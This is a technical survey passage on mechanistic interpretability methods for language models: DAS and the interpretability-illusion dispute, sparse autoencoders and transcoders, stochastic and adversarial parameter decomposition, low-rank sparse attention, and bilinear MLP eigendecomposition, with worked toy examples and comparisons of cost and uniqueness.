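An analyst can avoid fixed axes by learning the direction itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by gradient descent. It looks for a direction v along which copying a value from prompt A into prompt B changes the output as intended. If h_A and h_B are the two activations, the copy, called a patch, produces

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed through a pathway the model does not normally use. The direction v may combine a disconnected direction, which differs between the prompts but has no downstream effect, with an unrelated dormant direction, which hardly varies between prompts but would affect the output if it did. The patch measures the difference along the disconnected part and writes it partly along the dormant part, which changes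 the output.

Their smallest example has three hidden neurons with values (x, 0, x) for an input x, and the output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The network therefore returns x through the third neuron. On input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the value from input 5 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes them to (3, 2, 1). The output rises from 1 to 5, even though the patch leaves the third neuron unchanged.

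Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the inhibition heads and the name movers of the IOI circuit and contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity are disconnected. Using DAS, they nevertheless found a direction in this activity that reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%, whereas patching the entire MLP raised the difference by 8%. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

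In the residual stream after layer 8, DAS found a direction that passed the same checks. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that the name movers cannot read. It also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, which comes from the gradient of the attention scores rather than from training. Merullo and colleagues compared their result with this gradient direction. Makelov and colleagues argue that the residual stream is safer because everything at a given position has to pass through it.

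The problem extends to weight edits. Rank-one changes to an MLP matrix can make a model state a different fact, and researchers had already found that this works even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues showed that one popular editing method is often nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the edit had almost no effect.

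### The dispute over the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They argued that activations normally vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. In the three-neuron network, even the third neuron's direction, the one direction that everyone agreed was faithful, has a disconnected part, because some combinations of the second and third neurons cancel in the output. When Wu and colleagues removed this part, only 20% of the patch's effect remained, so the direction failed the test.

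The 20% depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length one. Rescaling it to unit length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along that vector restores the whole effect, contrary to Wu and colleagues' claim that rescaling would make the loss larger. Removing the disconnected part of the illusory direction and rescaling gives the same vector, so the test fails to separate the two directions in this network, which still supports the criticism. The test is more informative for a real MLP, whose output has hundreds of dimensions.

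Wu and colleagues also disputed the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. However, a logit difference can shrink by half without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components contribute to the signal, so a change of that size is large for one component. Wu and colleagues' objection on factual recall is stronger, because each direction had been trained and tested on the same pair of facts and might have learned merely to produce one answer.

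Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also listed as an author of the later ICLR version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compares every learned patch with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. The whole-activation patch involves no training, so its effect reflects what the network itself passes on. Let Δ be the change in the activation between two prompts and w the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. For small changes, a patch along a unit vector d has the effect (w·d)(d·Δ), and the effects of a complete set of perpendicular directions add up to w·Δ, the effect of the whole patch. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole patch only if the other directions have a combined effect of the opposite sign.

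For example, if Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the whole patch has an effect of 1. Patching only the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and patching only the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21. If w is (0, 1) instead, the whole patch has no effect, but patching only the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. This is the simplest form of the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues.

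Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS directions throughout six small models. Patching these directions had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, only the learned direction had a significant positive effect, and it was usually small. The excess came largely from the training objective. Just before the output, directions trained with cross-entropy typically had 1.6 to 3 times the effect of changing the entire input, while directions trained to match that effect came within about 3% of it. Inside the network, holding attention patterns fixed removed more than half of the total excess. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore weak evidence without the whole-activation result for comparison.

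Even then, the comparison is only about size. The residual direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also exceeds the whole activation, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

Singular directions are less exposed to this problem. An input singular vector with a nonzero singular value is perpendicular to every input direction its matrix maps to zero, so every part of it affects the matrix's output, though that output may not affect later layers. A swap at normal strength also barely changes the value along a dormant direction, because that value hardly differs between prompts. Amplifying the swap can make this small change large. Multiplied by 20, a swap along the direction in head 11.7 with the near-zero mask would change its output by 8.4, almost exactly as much as a normal swap along the most strongly gendered direction in head 10.9.

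### Evidence for modular and distributed functions

The best evidence for a modular function would come from copying normal values along a few directions of one component between real prompts. This should reproduce most of the effect of copying the whole component, on prompts that weren't used to choose the directions. It should also leave other behaviours unchanged, and rotated directions from the same component should reproduce less of the effect. The swaps on masculine prompts come closest, reproducing about two thirds of the effect of changing the prompt. But those directions belong to several heads, so the function is distributed across heads, though compact within each one.

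In the IOI task, one direction of the residual stream carries name position well, but Wu and colleagues found that the heads supply it jointly. They trained a DAS direction for each head in layer 8 and measured how often copying the value along that direction produced the intended answer. The success rate was zero for every individual head, less than 20% for the two most important heads together, and about 48% for the combined output of the attention layer. A function is likely to be distributed when its parts have little effect separately but much more together, and when leaving out any one of them removes only part of the effect.

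Success rates can exaggerate this dependence, because a head that moves the logits halfway to a different answer scores zero. In the pronoun experiment, swapping only the masculine directions changed 8.9% of the answers, and swapping all the gendered directions changed 83.5%. The logits shifted by 1.9 and 3.6 respectively, so the masculine directions alone accounted for just over half of the full shift. Logit shifts are therefore a better measure of how a function is divided.

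Several common findings have two possible explanations. A sparse mask may keep a handful of independent modules or one function split across several singular directions. Several directions that pick out the same token may be redundant copies or parts of a single feature. Deleting one direction may have little effect because the model does not use it or because other heads compensate, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 are known to do. An experimenter can distinguish these last two cases by holding the later heads at their original values during the deletion. If the effect then becomes large, the model was using the direction.

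## Decompositions that allow overlapping directions

Masks on singular directions cannot isolate features that overlap, so several newer methods drop the requirement that directions be perpendicular. There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix or an activation as a sum of overlapping pieces, so these methods need another constraint. They usually require sparsity, meaning that most pieces are unnecessary on any one input.

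### Sparse dictionaries of activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers,

z = ReLU(Eh + b),

and rebuilds the activation as Dz + c. The columns of D are the dictionary directions, which have length one and may outnumber the dimensions of h. In the basic version, training minimises the average of

‖h − Dz − c‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second makes active entries costly. (Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the largest entries.)

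In the earlier example of three features 120° apart in a plane, PCA has no preferred axes. If exactly one feature is active at a time, always with strength 1, the penalty selects the true features even though they overlap. A dictionary of the three true directions rebuilds each activation with a single entry of 1. The encoder can find that entry because projecting feature 1 onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes the negative values. A dictionary of two perpendicular axes and their opposites can also rebuild every activation, but if one axis lies along feature 1, the other two features each need entries of 0.5 and 0.87, which raises the average total of the entries to 1.24. No dictionary of unit vectors can bring this average below 1, and only one with a direction along every feature reaches 1.

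The same penalty can lead training to the wrong directions. If two perpendicular features are both active at strength 1, the penalty is 2 when each is represented by its own direction, but only 1.41 when one extra direction halfway between them represents both. If the dictionary has spare capacity, training will therefore tend to add directions for common combinations, even if the model handles the two features separately. In a related failure called splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad direction with several narrower ones, each for a particular context. The number of directions then depends on the dictionary size the analyst chose.

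Absorption is harder to notice. The word "snake" always begins with S, so representing both features separately takes two dictionary entries. Training can use only one by adding the "begins with S" direction to the "snake" direction and leaving the "begins with S" entry at zero on that word. That entry then seems clear but unpredictably misses some words, although the model may represent the letter in all of them. *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes this failure.

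Dictionaries also vary between training runs. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders, which are sparse replacements for MLP layers, from five random starts and matched each direction with the most similar one from another run. The average cosine was 0.81 for transcoders that each replaced one layer, and 0.61 for transcoders whose features write to several layers. When they trained the transcoders to preserve the model's final output instead of each layer's activations, the averages fell to 0.44 and 0.35.

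The usual evaluations provide little evidence that a trained dictionary is right. In a control run by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) and summarised by Shi and colleagues, SAEs held near their random starting points scored almost as well as trained ones. This does not prove that trained dictionaries are wrong.

A more basic objection to any method that uses only activations is that it can find directions the network doesn't use. Texts about cooking and texts about law contain different words, so their activations will form separate groups in almost any network, trained or not. An SAE will find directions for those groups whether or not later layers use the difference. The chess experiment with random weights showed that training contributes much of what SAEs find, but it did not show that the network uses any particular direction.

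Another problem with transcoders is that they can split a single mechanism into many units. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* gives the example of a layer that applies one linear map to every input. A larger transcoder can always describe such a layer with more units, each active on fewer inputs. The units may correspond to real groups of inputs, but the layer has no separate mechanism for each.

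### Splitting the weights instead

Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed dividing a network's weights into parameter components. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network, though most of them may be zero. The components must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it has low rank and involves few matrices.

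None of these requirements concerns the angles between directions. Bushnaq and colleagues compare the approach to an SVD that allows more terms than the rank of the matrix and accounts for how later layers use the result.

The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. It keeps the k components with the highest estimates and runs the network on their sum alone. Training adjusts the components so that this reduced network reproduces the original output. One penalty keeps the sum of all the components close to the original weights, and another pushes each component towards low rank.

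*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, by three of the same researchers, describes several problems with the earlier method. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The analyst has to choose k in advance, and the toy results were very sensitive to that choice. Gradients describe only small changes, so they can give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing a component. The simplicity penalty shrank the recovered components to about 0.9 of their correct length.

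Their stochastic method starts with rank-one pieces of individual matrices, called subcomponents. For each input, a small trained network predicts the importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is uniform between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with importance 1 always stays intact, and one with importance 0 may be fully present, partly present or absent. Training requires the masked network to reproduce the original output and penalises high importance values.

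The partial removals guard against cancellation. If two subcomponents contribute +3 and −3 to an output, independent random masks change it by 3(r₁ − r₂), which gives a mean squared error of 1.5. Training can avoid this error by marking both as important.

### Five features and an identity matrix

A toy network shows the difference from the SVD most directly. It is the pentagon model, with five features in two dimensions, plus a two-by-two identity matrix I in the middle:

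f′ = ReLU(WᵀIWf + b).

The SVD of W has two terms with arbitrary axes. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* allowed 20 subcomponents for W, and training left only five of appreciable size. Each matched one column of W, with an average cosine of 1.000 and an average length 0.992 times the original. The method split the identity matrix into a sum of two rank-one pieces. It recovered the columns equally accurately in a larger network with 40 features in ten dimensions.

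Sparsity explains why the method prefers five pieces to two for W. When only feature 1 is active, the other four columns multiply zeros and can be removed safely. The SVD would need both of its terms, unless one of its axes happened to lie along that feature. If each feature is active with probability 0.05, the columns require 0.25 pieces per input on average and the singular terms about 0.45. If the features were active more than about 36% of the time, the two singular terms would be the more economical description. (A network trained on such dense features would not have stored all five anyway.)

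The identity matrix can't be split similarly, because it acts on every feature in the same way. Let w₁ to w₅ be the pentagon's unit vectors. The five pieces wᵢwᵢᵀ add up to 2.5 times the identity, so each must be scaled by 0.4. But when the input is w₁, the first scaled piece returns only 0.4w₁, and the other four supply the rest. None of them can be removed without changing the output. Splitting the matrix by feature would therefore increase the number of necessary pieces from two to five.

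The axes of the two recovered pieces are as arbitrary as those of an SVD. Unlike an SVD, the method also shows that the network needs both pieces on almost every input, so an analyst would group them into one component of rank two. A transcoder with enough units could instead assign a separate unit to each feature passing through the layer.

This test is easy in one respect, because each feature enters W through its own coordinate, and anyone who knew this could have read the answer off the columns of W. A matrix in the middle of a transformer usually doesn't have a separate input coordinate for each feature.

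### The dispute over MLP output weights

The two methods decompose another toy network differently. The network has 100 features, each with a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and one MLP layer of only 50 neurons. It should return xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for each feature value xᵢ. Both methods split the MLP's input matrix into 100 components, one per feature. The attribution-based method also splits the output matrix into about 100 components, whereas the stochastic method represents it as one component of rank 50.

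*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the earlier result to a poor choice of k. Leaving the output matrix whole can be defended on the grounds that separate output circuits would be a noisy way to build a network in which 100 features share 50 neurons. The features' patterns of neural activity overlap, so a piece meant to read one feature's result would also pick up others. Applying one linear map to the whole layer avoids adding that noise. This is a reply to the objection that a method that leaves the matrix whole seems to explain little, because turning the activity of 50 neurons into results for 100 features is the interesting part.

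The experiments favour the defence for this network. When the researchers set the importance penalty too high, the stochastic method also split the output matrix into roughly one piece per feature, but the masked network reproduced the original poorly. Bushnaq and colleagues later found that this splitting largely disappeared once they prevented the masks from becoming negative. These results do not show that output matrices in language models work the same way.

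The test network's 100 input directions are linearly independent in a 1,000-dimensional space, so suitable linear readouts could recover every feature without interference. Splitting the input matrix therefore does not show that the method can handle more features than input dimensions. In *Compressed Computation Is (Probably) Not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues (2025) attribute the network's apparent success to noise from the random embedding. They dispute that the task requires computation in superposition, which had seemed necessary because there are twice as many functions as neurons. The embedding is also fixed during training, whereas a language model can move its features to reduce harmful interference or exploit useful overlaps.

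The method recovered functions spread over more than one layer. When the 50 neurons in the same kind of network were divided between two MLP layers, the subcomponents for each feature came from both layers. A version with three layers and 102 features also worked, although the results varied with the random start. The researchers grouped the subcomponents by hand, using their knowledge of the task.

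### Adversarial masks

Random masks seldom produce the worst combination. In the example with +3 and −3, the worst choice keeps one contribution and removes the other, giving a squared error of 9 instead of the average of 1.5. With thousands of subcomponents, the gap between the worst and average error can be far larger. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without further protection, a search for damaging masks could make the network's reconstruction worse than random. Their adversarial method therefore adds such a search to training. Each step adjusts one set of masks to increase the error and trains the decomposition to keep the error low under those masks.

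It also changes the definition of simplicity. Some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activation's projection onto the reading direction was positive and the other when it was negative. A rank-one matrix can contain both, just as one singular axis can carry opposite features. The new loss includes a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. One subcomponent important 1,000 times adds a penalty of 1,000 log₂(1,001), or about 9,970, while two that are each important 500 times add about 8,970 together, so the loss favors separating the two computations.

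The method adds a remainder term to each matrix's components so that they sum exactly to the original weights. It always treats this remainder as removable, so the reconstruction error increases if the remainder contains computations that the model needs.

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available for its 24 matrices, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token position. The matrices have rank 768 at most, so SVDs could return as many as 18,432 terms. The adversarial method therefore used fewer directions than the SVD allows. Its advantage, if the decomposition is right, lies in choosing directions that the model needs only on some inputs. (The comparison experiments used transcoders, so they do not measure how many singular terms the model would need under the same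 masks.)

Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. Keeping all the subcomponents but not the remainder gave a loss of 2.72.

Longer searches for damaging masks also showed that many supposedly removable subcomponents were necessary. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting all the model's matrices to zero gives a divergence of 67.

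Complete resistance to the search may be the wrong goal, because the search can exploit interference. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each contribute +0.01 or −0.01 to an output at random. Their sum is typically about 1. A search that removes all the negative contributions can raise it to about 50, although no single circuit matters. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by requiring the evaluation masks to be the same for every text in a batch, so the search has to find faults common to many inputs. They have no firm rule for how much resistance is enough.

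### How the language-model results compare

The adversarial method initially appeared better than transcoders because it raised the loss less for the same number of active units. Much of that lead came from the training objective. Transcoders are normally trained to reproduce each layer, whereas the adversarial method is trained to preserve the model's final output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both to preserve the final output, the adversarial method no longer had a consistent lead. One set of transcoders with 16 active units per layer raised the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for the adversarial method.

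The parameter method was more consistent than the transcoders when the test conditions changed. Transcoders trained on unmodified inputs to every layer raised the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when they processed each other's errors. The parameter method raised it by about 0.32 to 0.42 in all three test conditions. Some transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for a particular set of errors instead of reproducing each MLP's function.

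There is also good evidence against splitting. As Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 by a stricter count, whereas transcoders used nearly all their added capacity. In a second test, 57% of the units in a small transcoder had several similar counterparts in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for the parameter method. This test is less convincing because the parameter method's subcomponents often had no close counterpart at all in another run.

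Across random starts, the average best cosine was 0.48 for writing directions and 0.52 for reading directions. For whole rank-one pieces it was only 0.28, up from 0.01 before training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a faithful decomposition would be one useful description among many, and an analyst could not assume that each subcomponent was a unit of the model's own computation.

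### Computations across attention heads

A parameter decomposition can treat all the query weights in a layer as one matrix, so a single subcomponent can cover several heads. In the second layer of the language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found a query subcomponent that was important on 96.7% of tokens and a key subcomponent that was important on 99.8%. Together they directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced this attention in every head that normally had it. Analyzing one head at a time would have divided this function among several singular terms.

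Other functions were concentrated in fewer heads. A query subcomponent that responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacted with key subcomponents for "it" and "there", mostly in one head and less in a second. Nonzero weights in several heads are only weak evidence of a shared function, so the removal experiment is stronger evidence than the finding that nearly all the subcomponents spanned heads.

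A test on "The princess lost her crown" shows how much a mask can leave out. The full model gave "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents, selected without adversarial masks, gave it 0.895 on their own and suggested a simple explanation, in which one path carried gender information and another detected the verb. But when a search chose masks for the subcomponents judged irrelevant, the probability fell below 0.0005. Selecting with adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents, and a new search still lowered the probability to 0.443. The six subcomponents alone do not suppress the computations that favour other answers, and learned masks on singular directions could also leave out this kind of suppression.

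Low-rank sparse attention, from He and colleagues, replaces an attention layer with many small units, only a few of which are active at each position. Each unit reads one direction from the attended tokens and writes one direction to the residual stream, so its OV matrix has rank one. The query and key weights have more dimensions, and groups of units share them. The units' directions can overlap, and one unit can perform a function that the original layer spreads over several heads.

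He et al. applied the method to Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B. They found narrower versions of known attention behaviours, including induction, and a family of units for arithmetic in Llama. In automated ratings, the units were about as interpretable as SAE features. Some units were spread over several original heads, which supports analysing a whole layer. But training only requires the units to reproduce the layer's output, so they need not add up to its weights, and they could split one attention function into several, as a transcoder can with an MLP.

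### When an orthogonal decomposition works

Bilinear MLPs are a useful counterexample to the idea that interpretable directions must come from an overcomplete dictionary. Such a layer applies two matrices to its input and multiplies the results entry by entry, with no other nonlinear function. For any chosen output direction, its response to an input x is therefore xᵀQx, where the weights alone determine the symmetric matrix Q. The eigenvectors vₖ of Q are perpendicular, and

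xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ·x)².

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025) found that a few eigenvectors often accounted for most of a bilinear layer's contribution to one output. In an image classifier, these eigenvectors looked like parts of handwritten digits, and the researchers used them to construct images that fooled the network. They also traced small circuits in language models from the weights, using SAE features as the inputs and outputs.

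The method succeeds partly because it decomposes the layer separately for each output. The eigenvectors for one output are perpendicular, but they may overlap with those for another, so the layer as a whole can have more directions than dimensions. The matrix Q also includes the layer's nonlinear computation, which the SVD of an ordinary MLP's input matrix leaves out.

An eigenvector can still mix features. If an output multiplies two features with perpendicular directions a and b, the eigenvectors are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, with eigenvalues of 1/2 and −1/2. An analyst has to read the two eigenvectors together to recover the product. An orthogonal decomposition can therefore be exact and informative even when its axes don't each match a single feature.

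### Cost, data and uniqueness

The methods make different practical demands, and the model sizes below refer to published applications discussed here.

| Method | Data needed | Is the result unique? | Main cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of weights | None | Yes, apart from signs, if singular values differ | One standard calculation per matrix | Llama-8B for spectra, Gemma-2 2B for circuits |
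| SAE | Many activations | Not guaranteed | Training a dictionary | GPT-4, one layer |
| Parameter decomposition | Many inputs and model outputs | Not guaranteed | Training subcomponents and an importance predictor | 67 million parameters |
| Low-rank sparse attention | Many activations | Not guaranteed | Training a replacement for each layer | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Bilinear eigendecomposition | None once outputs are chosen | Yes, apart from signs, if eigenvalues differ | One calculation per output, but the model needs bilinear layers | Small language models |

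Parameter decomposition is by far the hardest of these to scale. Bushnaq and colleagues' importance predictor has about 540 million parameters, based on the dimensions they list, which is eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. Training processed about 13 billion tokens, with several adversarial updates at each step. By comparison, an SVD of one of the model's matrices takes about a second on an ordinary computer.

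The SVD's uniqueness does not make its directions more likely to be features. When SAE runs find different directions, an analyst can at least see that the data and the objective do not determine a single set. Agreement between runs would be reassuring only if the runs were not all prone to the same error, such as absorption.

Unlike the SVD, a parameter decomposition can identify weights as unnecessary if they matter only for activations that never occur. But that result holds only for the kinds of input used in training. Weights that seem unnecessary on ordinary text may be essential for a rare language or an unusual instruction, so an analyst who wants to edit or remove them has to test those cases too.
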